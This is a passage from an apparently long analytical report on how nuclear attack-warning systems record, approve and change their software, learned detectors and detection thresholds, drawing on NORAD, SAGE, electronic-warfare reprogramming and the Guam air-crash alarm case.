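President Obama ordered a wider search for weaknesses. According to Blair, investigators found that the silos had internet connections through which hackers could have shut down the missiles' guidance. But Robert Morris, a retired colonel who co-wrote the resulting report, told VICE News that "everything came back clean". The report is classified, so outsiders can't check which account is right. Unrecorded connections would not be unusual, however. Borja quotes military testers who found that systems several decades old had technology updates "that were not part of the original design or security plan".

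### What a parts list would have missed

The card in Wyoming appears to have been the right part in the right slot. An auditor comparing part numbers with the approved list would have passed it, and nothing public suggests that the list was wrong. Even a functional test right after installation might have succeeded, because the squadron ran for about ten more hours. The maintenance record needed the result of a physical check, such as "card flush with its neighbors, checked with a straightedge", with a name and a time. If vibration moved the card later, that entry would have been out of date by 2 a.m., which is a good argument for hardware that holds the card in place.

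A maintenance log can also shorten a search. During those 45 minutes, an entry showing that one of the five centers had received a new card the previous afternoon would have been an excellent clue. It is not known whether anyone on duty looked for such an entry.

The clearer failure was in following up the 1998 findings. Status accounting usually tracks approved changes, so a recommendation that nobody approves or rejects can go untracked. Each recommendation needs an owner, a deadline and a recorded decision, even if the decision is to do nothing. The case for this is strong, but it rests on one type of computer in the missile force and provides little evidence about how well warning centers keep their records.

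### The record a learned detector needs

Each version of a learned detector is a file of perhaps millions of numbers, usually called weights (the θ of the scoring formula). A technician can follow a wire by hand, but nobody can tell by reading two of these files which version will miss a launch. A baseline for the detector has to include the weights and much else.

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
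| Weights | The file itself and its fingerprint, a short number computed from the whole file that almost certainly changes if any part of the file does |
| Preprocessing | Every step that turns a raw sensor reading into the detector's input, with the code version |
| Thresholds | The value in force for each sensor, and the date it took effect |
| Sensor calibration | The table that converts the sensor's raw counts into brightness, and when engineers last measured it |
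| Hardware | The processor, its mathematical software and the precision of its arithmetic |
| Training data and labels | Every recording used or left out, its label, and who assigned that label on what evidence |
| Training code | The version and all its settings |
| Random seeds | The numbers that start the random choices made in training, such as the order of the examples |

The weights, preprocessing, thresholds, calibration and hardware together determine whether a given set of readings raises an alarm. The training data, labels, code and seeds don't affect a frozen detector, but engineers need them to explain a mistake or produce a corrected version. Engineers can detect accidental changes to a file by checking its fingerprint, but to guard against a deliberate swap they also need a digital signature and a record of where the file came from.

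Labels need particular care because launches are rare. Borja cites ground controllers for the Space-Based Infrared System, the US warning satellites, who counted about 8,000 infrared events a year and could attribute only 200 of them to missile launches. If analysts mislabeled 1 percent of the other 7,800 as launches, they would add 78 false examples to the 200 true ones. An engineer who later finds the error has to know which versions of the detector were trained on those labels.

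Recording random seeds is useful but can't replace storing a copy of the weights. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. A machine that keeps three significant digits calculates (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because it rounds away each 0.4, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. Processors that do many additions in parallel may not do them in the same order twice. Over millions of training steps, these differences can produce different weights from the same data, code and seed.

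### A change outside the weights file

An invented detector with only two weights shows why the record has to go beyond the weights file. For each hot spot it calculates

s = 0.01b + 0.02t

where b is the spot's brightness above the background and t is the number of seconds it has lasted. It raises an alarm when s is at least 0.85. Preprocessing supplies b by taking the brightness of the hot pixel and subtracting the median, or middle value, of the eight pixels around it.

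A programmer then replaces the median with the mean, the ordinary average, because the mean is faster to compute. Nobody records the change, since it seems to affect only speed. The table gives the scores for three hot spots that have each lasted five seconds.

| Event | Hot pixel | Surrounding pixels | Score with median | Score with mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, heat on one pixel | 180 | Eight at 100 | 0.90, alarm | 0.90, alarm |
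| Launch, heat spread over two pixels | 180 | Seven at 100, one at 180 | 0.90, alarm | 0.80, no alarm |
| Warm ground beside a dead pixel | 170 | Seven at 100, one at 0 | 0.80, no alarm | 0.925, alarm |

In the second row, the bright neighbor raises the mean background from 100 to 110, so brightness above background falls from 80 to 70 and the detector misses a launch. In the third row, the dead pixel lowers the mean to 87.5 and produces a false alarm. The weights and threshold are the same in every row, so an auditor who compares their fingerprints with the baseline will find nothing wrong.

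Suppose the missed launch is discovered, and engineers replay it in a test laboratory that still uses the median, as the documents require. The detector there raises an alarm, so they cannot reproduce the fault. They propose lowering the threshold to 0.80, although the threshold did not cause the miss. If the board approved the change, the live detector would catch that launch, but it would also raise an alarm for ordinary warm ground with a reading of 170 and eight neighbors at 100, which scores exactly 0.80.

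Engineers can guard against this by storing raw sensor recordings with the baseline, along with the score that the approved version gives each one. At every audit they run the recordings through the whole installed system, from raw reading to alarm, and investigate any score that differs from the stored one by more than rounding can explain. The recordings have to include awkward cases, because the system would have passed a check that used only the launch in the first row.

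## Who approves a change, and how fast

Once engineers know exactly what is installed, someone has to decide whether to change it. That person needs to understand the effects of the change and have authority over everyone who must carry it out. The US military has arranged this sometimes well and sometimes badly, and one of its better arrangements was for an air defense system from the 1950s.

### One change from request to release

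SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment) was the computer network that tracked aircraft over North America and guided interceptors toward Soviet bombers. It didn't watch for missiles, but its programmers also had to change software that others were using around the clock. The SAGE Programming Agency (1970), an Air Force unit in Arizona that was taking over this work from a contractor, described its procedures in a manual and in operating instructions issued mostly in 1971.

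If controllers wanted the program to keep an aircraft's track on the screen longer after radar lost it, they would submit a design change suggestion. In the first three working days of each month, a committee of programmers from every part of the system worked out how the new suggestions would affect their own areas. Their recommendations went to the headquarters of Aerospace Defense Command, which operated SAGE. A review committee there approved or rejected each suggestion, sometimes after asking for a feasibility study.

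An approved suggestion became a formal program change with a coordinator, normally the most experienced programmer available in the division most affected. The coordinator's team first wrote a design specification in language that operators could follow. It had to list any changes needed in connected systems, including NORAD's operations center and the Army's air defense command, because a change in SAGE, such as making a track last longer, might cause problems for a computer elsewhere. A second specification described the program itself, and reviewers checked that it was detailed enough for any other programmer to write the code from it.

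Testing had three levels. The programmer tested the altered subprogram, the coordinator tested the assembled parts, and a version coordinator tested the whole system, using a replay tool to repeat identical conditions. The coordinator also had to report anything the team could not test locally.

The change then went onto a new master tape. The list of changes closed two working days before loading, and the division chiefs signed it. Staff compared the new tape with the old one and ran a full-system test the same day. If the test failed, they postponed the load. Operators were supposed to receive a plain description of the new version at least three days before it went into use. New tapes normally came no more than once every two weeks.

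Some changes took a different route. The agency could itself approve an improvement that left the operational specifications unchanged, such as one that saved memory or running time. Anyone in the air division could report a suspected error, and a division chief had three working days to judge whether the cause was the program, the equipment or a misreading of the specifications. The next tape could be issued early if it carried a correction in the most serious category. Headquarters could also authorize the early release of a new feature, but only after it had passed all required tests.

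The error procedure let staff close a report if they were "unable to duplicate" the problem, with operator error as a possible explanation. NORAD's review board could not reproduce the leak of November 1979, and under this rule a fault of that kind could have been dropped from the list while it was still in the system. Because the instructions describe what staff were supposed to do, they are weaker evidence than a record of what staff did.

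### Divided authority over 427M

In SAGE, the command that used the software decided what it should do, and one agency made the changes. NORAD's commander had much less control over 427M, the computer system behind the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. The GAO found that in the mid-1970s eight contractors were building it under four Air Force contract offices, only one of them at NORAD. The Electronic Systems Division in Massachusetts handled the communications software and the operators' consoles, NORAD handled the missile-warning software, and a third office handled the displays. A change to a message format could therefore involve several contracts, most of which NORAD didn't control.

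NORAD's commander asked three times for the program office to move to Colorado Springs. In 1975 the program's managers moved, but control of the contracts stayed in Massachusetts. In 1977 an Air Force review group called the management severely fragmented and recommended a single contracting manager. The Electronic Systems Division rejected this. That June, NORAD signed a contract with Ford Aerospace that in effect duplicated one the division already had with the same company. Defense contract officials objected that it would be hard to check the charges or make the company comply.

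NORAD couldn't choose its own computers either. The Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had decided in 1970 that NORAD would use the military's standard machines. Those machines proved too small, and NORAD had to put off 49 missile-warning requirements.

NORAD took over all the remaining contracts in September 1979 and hired experienced acquisition staff. By 1981 its commander was responsible for buying all its computers. But the first large false alarm came in November 1979 and the others followed in June 1980, so putting one organization in charge did not quickly make the system safe. The GAO attributed the alarms to faulty procedures and missing software checks, not to the divided management that had caused the delays.

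Meanwhile, the Air Force had been splitting up the rest of the warning system. It gave the sensors to Strategic Air Command and the communications equipment to Air Force Communications Command, while Air Force Systems Command developed new equipment. NORAD's commander still directed operations but managed little beyond the command post in Cheyenne Mountain. Hart and Goldwater attributed this partly to pressure from Congress to shrink the air defense headquarters. They found no evidence that the arrangement had contributed to the June alarms, but considered it bad for management. They wanted the secretary of defense to study putting the system's resources under one commander. They also wanted the people who decide whether an attack is under way to be separate from those who decide how to respond, which is a reason not to give everything to Strategic Air Command.

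The senators and the auditors disagreed about whether slow approvals were to blame. Hart and Goldwater complained that NORAD bought warning computers under the same rules as computers for payroll, and that a typical upgrade took five to seven years. They wanted an exemption from the rules. The GAO compared 427M with a typical NORAD computer upgrade, phase by phase:

| Phase | Typical upgrade | 427M |
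|---|---|---|
| From the first request to the contract | 34 months | 34 months |
| From the contract to initial operation | 30 months | 121 months |

The approvals for 427M took no longer than usual. Almost all the delay came afterwards, when several organizations had to make unsuitable computers work together, so faster approval would have helped little. This is only one system, but its dated milestones are better evidence than the senators' general complaint.

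### Major and minor changes

Organizations sort changes into major and minor because a change board that examined every trivial correction would have little time for the serious ones. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Standard Process for Configuration Change Management (CCM)* (2024), which is not specific to warning systems, defines a major engineering change as one that affects an item's function, performance or interchangeability. A minor change has little or no significant effect on any of these.

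Under this process, the program office first decides whether a request deserves a formal proposal. It then checks the proposal's effect on cybersecurity and agrees on its classification. Specialists in areas such as engineering, testing and logistics review the proposal before the board meets. Board members advise but don't vote, and the chairperson, normally the program manager, makes the decision alone. The target is 90 calendar days from formal proposal to signed decision. In SAGE, Aerospace Defense Command made the decision itself, but under this process the command that uses the system can only request a change and recommend a decision.

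An older set of Army criteria, *Data Delivery Description Engineering Change*, is more exact. A change is Class I, or major, if it takes performance, reliability, interfaces or certain other properties outside their specified limits. All other changes are Class II.

That test works badly for a learned detector. Suppose the specification requires a detector to recognize at least 98 of 100 recorded launches. The old version recognizes 99 and misses a launch from a submarine. The retrained version also recognizes 99, but misses a launch from a silo that the old version recognized. The change looks minor because both versions meet the specification. SAGE's dividing line has the same problem, because retraining can leave the operational specification unchanged. It would be safer to treat every retraining as major unless engineers can show which events it affects.

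Changing a detection threshold alters the balance between false alarms and missed detections, so whoever is responsible for that balance should approve the change, even when it is a single number.

### Fast and slow routes in electronic warfare

The Air Force has long experience of changing detectors quickly. A fighter's radar warning receiver identifies nearby radars by comparing their signals with a stored library, much as a missile-warning system uses signature templates. If an enemy alters a radar, the receiver may misidentify or fail to recognize it. Updating such equipment is called electronic warfare reprogramming.

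The U.S. Air Force's *Electronic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (1994), which is no longer in force, set out three speeds and was unusually explicit about what each meant.

| Priority | Typical reason | Pace of work |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | The equipment cannot respond adequately to a threat, and the situation demands immediate action | Around the clock until finished |
| Urgent | A fault might seriously threaten the mission | Full time in working hours, with a goal of 10 days |
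| Routine | A minor fault, with no hazard to people or equipment | Included in the next scheduled update |

Who could approve a change depended on its type as well as its urgency. The operational command could authorize changes to tactics, equipment settings and mission data, including the threat library. Changes to hardware and underlying software normally went through Air Force Materiel Command, which maintained the equipment. Even in an emergency, a combat headquarters that lost contact with the reprogramming centers could not write new threat data and could change only tactics and the settings that aircrews could adjust themselves.

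The Department of the Air Force's *Electromagnetic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (2021) was the current manual in March 2026, when the 51st Fighter Wing's *Electromagnetic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (2026) added local rules to it.

The 8th Fighter Wing's *Electronic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming (EWIR)* (2013), from Kunsan Air Base in South Korea, describes how a change reaches an aircraft. One message describes how a threat has changed and how this affects the wing's equipment. A second describes how the reprogramming center plans to compensate, and the new software appears on a classified network. Headquarters then authorizes its use. Even then, nobody may alter an aircraft until a specialist pilot has briefed the wing's operations group commander on the effects and the commander has approved. To save time in an exercise or crisis, technicians download the software and put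 it in their loading device while they wait for approval.

The 442d Fighter Wing aims to reprogram its first aircraft within two hours of the maintenance units being told to start. Those two hours cover only installation, so the full response to a new threat takes longer, because others must first analyze the threat and write and test the update. According to the wing's *Electronic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming Procedures* (2022), the messages may be a few hours apart in an exercise and several months apart for a routine upgrade.

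Attack-warning centers could adopt several of these practices. Under the 1994 rules, the reprogramming center had to describe the harm that might come from installing a change and from not installing it. Most approval forms cover only the harm from installing it. The 8th Fighter Wing practices at least quarterly, so its people don't have to learn the fast route during a crisis, and it returns the equipment to its original configuration afterwards unless headquarters directs otherwise. It also records reprogramming times by aircraft tail number. At the 442d, however, spoken instructions are enough for each step, and the units compile their records when the work is over. That may be sensible on a flight line under threat, but a warning center should have written approval before it loads anything.

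The comparison is limited because a wing can reprogram one aircraft and check the result before moving to the next, while one altered processor at a warning center may feed every command post at once. The receiver's library is also more like a set of missile signatures than a learned model, so the fast route suits adding a signature much better than retraining a model, whose effects are harder to predict.

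### Which current rules reach attack warning

The strictest US software reviews protect nuclear weapons themselves. The Air Force's nuclear certification program covers software that could help to authorize, arm, launch or release a weapon. For the most critical programs, an organization independent of the developer performs a nuclear safety cross-check analysis, looking for errors or malicious code that could contribute to an accidental or unauthorized launch. Attack-warning software only informs people, so it is unclear whether these criteria apply to it. But a false warning could lead someone to order a nuclear strike, even if the weapon is well protected against accidental and unauthorized launch.

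Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, comes closest to a rule about retraining. It requires regression tests when engineers change an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon system after operational testing, to confirm that its safety features still work. If machine learning changes how such a system operates, the system has to go through testing again. But the directive excludes systems that are not weapons. It might cover a learned component that helps guide interceptors, but it would not cover the same component in a radar that only warned of an attack.

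The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, applies more broadly, to military AI in general. That includes systems that support decisions, so a learned warning detector would count. States that endorse the declaration agree to test such systems throughout their lives and to check that self-learning or continuously updated ones have not lost critical safety features. But it is not legally binding, and it leaves each state to decide who approves an update. The first version, from February 2023, also called for human control over all actions critical to informing decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. That would have covered attack warning almost directly, but the November version left it out.

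The binding rules mostly do not cover warning systems, and the one text that does has no means of enforcement. Approval of a retrained warning detector would therefore depend mainly on ordinary configuration control, whose distinction between major and minor changes is unsuitable for such detectors, and on any classified rules the warning commands have.

### Speed against review

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy memorandum of January 2026 called for the department to be able to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. The target concerned commercial, general-purpose models, and a warning detector would be a different kind of product. Still, 30 days is a third of the time the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center allows for a decision on one formal proposal. In July the U.S. Air Force's *Interim Air Force Guidance for Requirements Process* (2026) ended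 the existing procedure for urgent operational needs and set up a pilot for a new one, but kept the ordinary form for modification requests.

A dispute that spring raised the question of whether a vendor could bypass the approving authority. The Pentagon had labeled the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the two disagreed about limits on military use of its models. In court, government lawyers argued that the company might disable or alter its model during military operations. Anthropic replied that it lacked the access to do so, and that any update would need the approval of the government and its cloud provider. Whichever side was right, a buyer shouldn't have to rely on a vendor's assurance. If the model runs from a copy on government computers that only the government can replace, the vendor can propose a new version but cannot install it.

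Reviewers may underestimate the case for speed. An enemy can test a new missile at any time, and the system may not recognize it until someone updates the templates. Known weaknesses also persist while people wait for permission or money, as NORAD found with its isolated test computer.

A review is worth the wait if it reduces risk by more than the delay adds. Suppose, for illustration, that a 90-day review cuts the chance that a change introduces a serious new fault from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, a reduction of 1.5 percentage points. If the fault the change would fix has a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of causing equally serious harm, waiting 90 days adds a risk of about 0.9 percent, and the review is worthwhile. If the daily chance is 1 in 1,000, the wait adds nearly 9 percent, and the review does more harm than good. At that rate, a 10-day review would add about 1 percent, and would be worthwhile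 if it caught most of what the longer one catches.

Nobody knows these probabilities for a real warning system, and a false alarm and a missed attack are not equally bad. But the calculation supports having more than one approval speed, and it shows that urgency should depend on the fault being repaired, so the release of a newer model is not an emergency if the installed one works.

A warning center can cut the time spent waiting for a monthly meeting or a sign-off at little risk, because waiting finds no faults. It can keep someone with authority on call, prepare the installation in parallel, or approve some kinds of change in advance. Cutting tests is much riskier, above all for retrained models. An emergency route is reasonable for a new signature that engineers can check against stored recordings in an afternoon. A retrained model should go to the full board even in a crisis. Until the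 tests are done, operators can keep using the old version, with a temporary rule or an extra analyst to cover its known weakness.

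## Setting the detection threshold

A proposal to change a detection threshold may consist of one number, and a change board could approve it in a minute. Engineers can calculate how many false alarms and missed missiles the new setting will produce. But sensor measurements cannot settle whether catching one more missile in seven justifies thirty more false alarms a year, because that depends on the harm each kind of mistake would cause.

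### Why the two errors are linked

Signal detection theory, the mathematics of choosing a threshold, grew out of radar. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) traces the theory's basic measures to research during the Second World War, and the standard graph of the trade-off to radar work soon afterwards. Psychologists then adopted the theory, and Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, apply it to yes-or-no decisions from finding cancers to finding cracks in aircraft wings.

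The evidence for a detection decision can be treated as a single number, such as the pressure in an eye that may have glaucoma. Diseased eyes tend to have higher pressure, but some healthy eyes have high pressure and some diseased ones have low pressure. Any threshold in the range where the two groups overlap will therefore misjudge some eyes. Lowering it catches more disease but also flags more healthy people. In an illustrative example for breast cancer, a radiologist who lowers the threshold for acting from a 5 percent chance of cancer to 2 percent catches 95 of every 100 cancers, up from 80, but also flags 50 of every 100 healthy women, up from 20. Reducing both errors together requires better evidence, such as a sharper image or a second test.

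### The rule for placing a threshold

The likelihood ratio of a sensor reading x, written L(x), is the probability of that reading if an attack is under way divided by its probability if there is none. A ratio of 50 means that the reading is 50 times as likely during an attack as when there is none.

Let p be the probability of an attack before anyone sees the reading. The odds on an attack are then p/(1 − p), and the reading multiplies those odds by L(x). Let F be the harm of a false alarm, compared with correctly staying silent, and M the harm of a miss, compared with correctly giving warning. Raising the alarm risks F if there is no attack, and staying silent risks M if there is one. The alarm is the better choice when the new odds on an attack, multiplied by M, exceed F. Rearranged, the rule is to raise the alarm when

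L(x) > (1 − p)/p × F/M

The right-hand side is the odds against an attack, multiplied by the harm of a false alarm and divided by the harm of a miss. If the odds against an attack are 1,000 to 1 and a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, the reading has to be more than 10 times as likely in an attack as without one. Swets and colleagues credit the general formula to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954.

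Engineers can supply only some of these terms.

| Term | Basis for it | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the reading without an attack | Years of recordings from normal operation | Engineers, reliably for common events and poorly for rare ones |
| Probability of the reading in an attack | Test flights and simulations | Engineers, with less confidence |
| Odds against an attack | Intelligence and judgment, since there are no past attacks to count | Intelligence analysts and political leaders |
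| Cost of a false alarm relative to a miss | A view of which harms matter and how much | Political leaders |

The best detection threshold depends as much on the odds of an attack as on how bad each kind of error would be. *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* (Kaivanto and Steel, 2019) shows this with tuberculosis. Its example assumes the same test everywhere and always treats a missed case as 400 times as bad as a false diagnosis. At the US infection rate of 0.05 percent, the best threshold wrongly flags 1.6 percent of healthy people. In Lusaka province in Zambia, where the rate was 0.87 percent, it wrongly flags 78 percent of them. Those two rates differ by a factor of 17. Doctors can count tuberculosis cases, but nobody can estimate the probability of a nuclear attack this year to within that factor.

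### A worked example

A hypothetical sensor makes a million independent decisions a year, or one about every 32 seconds. With no missile present, its readings follow a normal curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A missile shifts the mean to 6 and leaves the spread unchanged. Dividing the missile curve by the no-missile curve at a reading x gives a likelihood ratio of e^(6x − 18). This ratio is 1 at a reading of 3, halfway between the means, and grows about 400-fold with each additional unit.

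The last column of the table gives the value of M/F at which each threshold would be the best choice, assuming one attack per century, or one decision in a hundred million.

| Threshold | False alarms a year | Attacks missed | How many times worse a miss must be than a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,350 | 0.1% | 100 million |
| 4 | 32 | 2.3% | 250,000 |
| 4.5 | 3.4 | 6.7% | 12,000 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 16% | 600 |

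Moving the threshold from 4 to 5 eliminates almost all the false alarms, but the sensor then misses about one attack in six instead of one in 44. An engineer could reasonably report the change as a hundredfold improvement, even though the sensor itself is no better. If those are the only two settings, the higher one is better only when a missed attack is less than about 23,000 times as bad as a false alarm. Someone may well judge that it is, but the engineer can't confirm that judgment by measurement.

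Kaivanto and Steel call working backwards like this reverse engineering. They stress that it yields the values that would justify a threshold, and that the people who chose it may have had other reasons, such as habit. The calculation is still a useful check. If the current setting makes sense only when a missed attack is as bad as 600 false alarms, a leader can reject that valuation without knowing anything about infrared sensors. Since the attack rate is a guess, engineers should show the result for several rates. At one attack per thousand years, every figure in the last column is ten times higher.

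The false-alarm column depends heavily on the bell curve being accurate far from its middle, where there are few recordings. Suppose unusual fires produce ten readings a year, with a mean of 5. About half will exceed a threshold of 5, adding five false alarms a year to the 0.3 in the table. A formula fitted to ordinary noise can therefore be badly wrong about the unusual events that cause most of the false alarms.

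### Requiring two sensors to agree

A second sensor adds evidence, so it can improve both rates, but only if engineers also lower each sensor's threshold. The next table gives the results for two sensors like the one above, assuming their errors are unrelated to each other.

| Rule | False alarms a year | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor above 4 | 32 | 2.3% |
| Either of two sensors above 4 | 63 | 0.05% |
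| Both sensors above 4 | 0.001 | 4.5% |
| Both sensors above 3 | 1.8 | 0.3% |

Requiring both sensors to agree at the old threshold almost eliminates false alarms but nearly doubles the misses, because a miss by either sensor now blocks the warning. With both thresholds set to 3, the pair produces fewer false alarms and fewer misses than the single sensor.

These gains shrink quickly if the errors are correlated. Suppose that one in a hundred of a sensor's false alarms has a cause that affects both sensors, such as a fault in a shared processor. With both thresholds at 4, the pair then produces about one false alarm every three years. It still avoids 99 percent of the single sensor's false alarms, but it produces about 300 times as many as the one per thousand years calculated for unrelated errors. Engineers would have trouble even detecting the shared cause, because it would occur so rarely.

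If the sensors' misses are correlated so that both fail on the same missiles, the two-sensor rule misses 2.3 percent of attacks instead of 4.5 percent, because the second sensor detects every missile that the first one detects. But accepting a report from either sensor then doesn't lower the miss rate any further, because neither sensor detects missiles that the other misses.

Swets and colleagues warn against including the same information twice, which doubles its weight. In the example, a reading of 4 has a likelihood ratio of about 400, so two independent readings of 4 have a combined ratio of about 160,000. If the second reading is a copy of the first, the ratio is still about 400, and a computer that multiplies the two will overstate the evidence by a factor of about 400.

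### How many alarms NORAD handled

Warning centers have several thresholds because they attach different actions to different levels of evidence. NORAD's conferences worked this way, and Hart and Goldwater reported how often NORAD held them.

| Conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display conferences | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Display conferences for possible threats to North America | 78 | 69 |

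Routine conferences rose from about four a day in 1979 to twelve a day in early 1980. Conferences on possible threats rose from about three every two weeks to more than five. The senators did not explain either increase. The routine count includes conferences about changes to sensors, so it isn't a false-alarm rate and can't show whether anyone had changed a threshold.

Over the same eighteen months, NORAD and the other posts held only four threat assessment conferences, the next level up. A decaying rocket body caused one. A Soviet training launch of four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands caused another, because one of the missiles had an unusual projected landing area. The other two followed the test-data leak of November 1979 and the chip failure of June 1980. A higher sensor threshold would not have prevented either of these, because no sensor had reported anything.

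A low first threshold is sensible if a display conference takes a few minutes of the duty officers' time. The senators wrote that the system had to be sensitive enough to miss no launches without overloading people with irrelevant information, and called this balance "a continuing problem". Frequent alarms also gradually lead people to stop taking them seriously. After the November alarm, Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote of a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me", according to papers in the National Security Archive.

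### Crises, launch plans and the other side

An attack is more likely during a crisis, so the rule gives a lower threshold. If the chance of an attack rises a hundredfold and the harm from each kind of error stays the same, the best threshold in the example falls from 5 to about 4.2. The share of attacks missed drops from 16 percent to about 4 percent, and false alarms rise from one every three or four years to about one a month.

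But a false alarm is also more dangerous in a crisis. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues, in the National Security Archive's summary, that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 might have gone worse during serious tension with Moscow, or if Soviet missile tests had happened at the same time. Officers might have been more nervous and launched the bombers, or done something worse. If the harm from a false alarm also rises a hundredfold relative to the harm from a miss, the two changes cancel and the threshold should stay where it was. The theory alone isn't enough to decide whether a warning system should become more sensitive in a crisis.

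The harm from a false alarm also depends on what people do in response. Hart and Goldwater defended the order to start the bombers' engines in June 1980, because bombers would have had only a few minutes to escape a real attack and many further steps separated starting an engine from striking a target. A low threshold for that order is defensible because crews can shut the engines down again, whereas a decision to launch missiles can't be reversed.

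In the late 1970s US war plans came to include launch under attack, which means firing missiles before incoming warheads destroy them. Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, believed this weakened an older safeguard, confirmation that an attack was in progress or had already occurred. Launch under attack raises both costs in the formula, because a late warning could lose the missiles and a false one could start a war. Both costs are lower if leaders intend to absorb an attack and retaliate with surviving forces, such as submarines. The right threshold therefore depends on the war plan, which sensor engineers don't write and may not be allowed to read.

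Estimates of the harm from a false alarm should also include the adversary's reaction. Five days after the November alarm, Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote privately to President Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". After the June alarms, reporters asked whether Soviet officers who saw American forces going on alert might raise their own alert level and start a chain reaction. A Pentagon official gave no assurance that this couldn't happen, and hoped that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

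The formula shows why the question was a good one. If Soviet officers saw bombers preparing to take off, they would have reason to think an attack more likely and would need less evidence from their own sensors to sound an alarm. An American threshold set too low could therefore lower the Soviet one. It isn't clear, though, that Soviet intelligence had noticed the November alert before American newspapers reported it.

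### The altitude alarm at Guam

In one documented case from air traffic control, people nearly eliminated nuisance alarms and then needed the alarm. On August 6, 1997, Korean Air flight 801, a Boeing 747, flew into a hill about three miles short of the airport on Guam, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000), the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, gives the details.

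Air traffic controllers at Guam had software that was supposed to warn them when an aircraft was too low or about to become so. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) installed it in 1990 to cover a radius of 55 nautical miles. It produced many nuisance alarms, and in 1993 FAA technicians developed a version that suppressed every alarm within 54 miles of the radar. Alarms could then sound only in a ring one mile wide, far out at sea. The Guam control center had submitted the change as a temporary solution, and the FAA's regional office approved it. The change took effect in February 1995.

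The FAA later couldn't tell investigators the specific reasons for the change, although its accident page, *Boeing 747-300*, attributes it to "reliability concerns". FAA evaluators noted in July 1995 that the alarm was suppressed but listed this as information requiring no action. A software update in 1996 kept the restriction, and an evaluation in April 1997 didn't mention it.

The FAA already had a warning about such restrictions from 1989, when a USAir jet struck power cables near Kansas City in an area where the agency had suppressed the same type of alarm. The NTSB asked the FAA to keep such areas as small as possible, and in 1993 the FAA reported that it had issued guidance to do so. The NTSB closed the matter as satisfactorily resolved in January 1994, the same month the FAA delivered the restricted software to Guam.

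After the crash, investigators simulated the flight with the original settings and found that the alarm would have sounded 64 seconds before impact. The NTSB concluded that this was enough time for the approach controller to alert the tower controller, and for the tower controller to alert the crew. It blamed the accident mainly on the captain's handling of the approach and the crew's failure to check it, and named the suppressed alarm as a contributing factor. The warning might still not have reached the crew in time, especially as the approach controller had stopped monitoring the flight.

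The nuisance alarms were a real problem. When the FAA restored the system 17 days after the crash, with adjustments to reduce false alerts, controllers still got about 18 nuisance alarms a day. At that rate, the restriction had prevented roughly 16,000 by the time of the crash. A manager might have found that many intolerable and looked for a narrower fix, but nothing in the record suggests that anyone compared those alarms with the accidents the system was meant to prevent.

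### Who should own the threshold

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that accepting any uncertain claim involves a value judgment, because "how sure we need to be" depends on how serious a mistake would be. In his example, as Kaivanto and Steel recount it, people should demand stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. On this view, anyone who sets a warning threshold, including an engineer, makes a moral choice.

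Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied that scientists should report probabilities and leave it to others to accept or reject hypotheses. A warning system could partly follow this advice by giving officers a score for each event instead of an alarm. But nobody can look at a million scores a year, so the system would still need a threshold to select which ones people see.

Engineers have a strong practical objection to political control, which is that a civilian leader can't tune a sensor. Settings may differ between sensors and change with the season, the angle of the sun and the age of the equipment, and a bad setting could blind a radar. If each adjustment needed a cabinet secretary's signature, engineers would stop proposing changes and the system would get worse.

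Leaders could meet both concerns by setting the permitted error rates and leaving engineers to choose the settings that achieve them. Swets and colleagues describe a version of this, in which someone fixes the highest tolerable rate of false alarms and the threshold is then set to catch as many real cases as possible within that limit. This method doesn't require an agreed probability of attack or a numerical value for the harm of missing one.

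One way the arrangement can fail is that leaders set requirements the equipment can't meet. Suppose they allow one false alarm a year and want the system to miss fewer than 1 percent of attacks. With the single sensor in the example, a threshold high enough to meet the false-alarm limit misses about 11 percent of attacks. Two independent sensors that must both exceed 3.2 would meet both requirements, with about 0.5 false alarms a year and 0.5 percent of attacks missed. But if one in a hundred of each sensor's false alarms has a shared cause, the pair produces about seven false alarms a year. Engineers therefore have to show leaders which combinations of false-alarm and miss rates are available before anyone sets a limit, and leaders have to decide whether to relax a requirement or pay for better equipment.

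Limiting only one kind of error is also dangerous. The Guam restriction, for example, would have satisfied almost any ceiling on nuisance alarms. An overall rate can hide a failure to detect one type of missile, so leaders would need to set limits for each important type. They would need separate limits for each action that an alarm can trigger, because mistakenly convening a conference is very different from mistakenly calling the president. They would also have to write down how many attacks the system may miss, which few politicians would want to do. Setting that number at zero would be useless, because in the example only a permanent alarm would miss nothing.

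Even with these problems, the division of labor is better than leaving the choice to whoever maintains the software. People who answer publicly for harm decide how much to accept, and engineers can adjust equipment without asking permission each time. The arrangement works best for false alarms, which the center can count. It is much harder to show that a system meets a limit on missed attacks when there have been no attacks. For crises, leaders could approve a second pair of limits in advance and name the official who may switch to them, so nobody has to invent a setting during an emergency.

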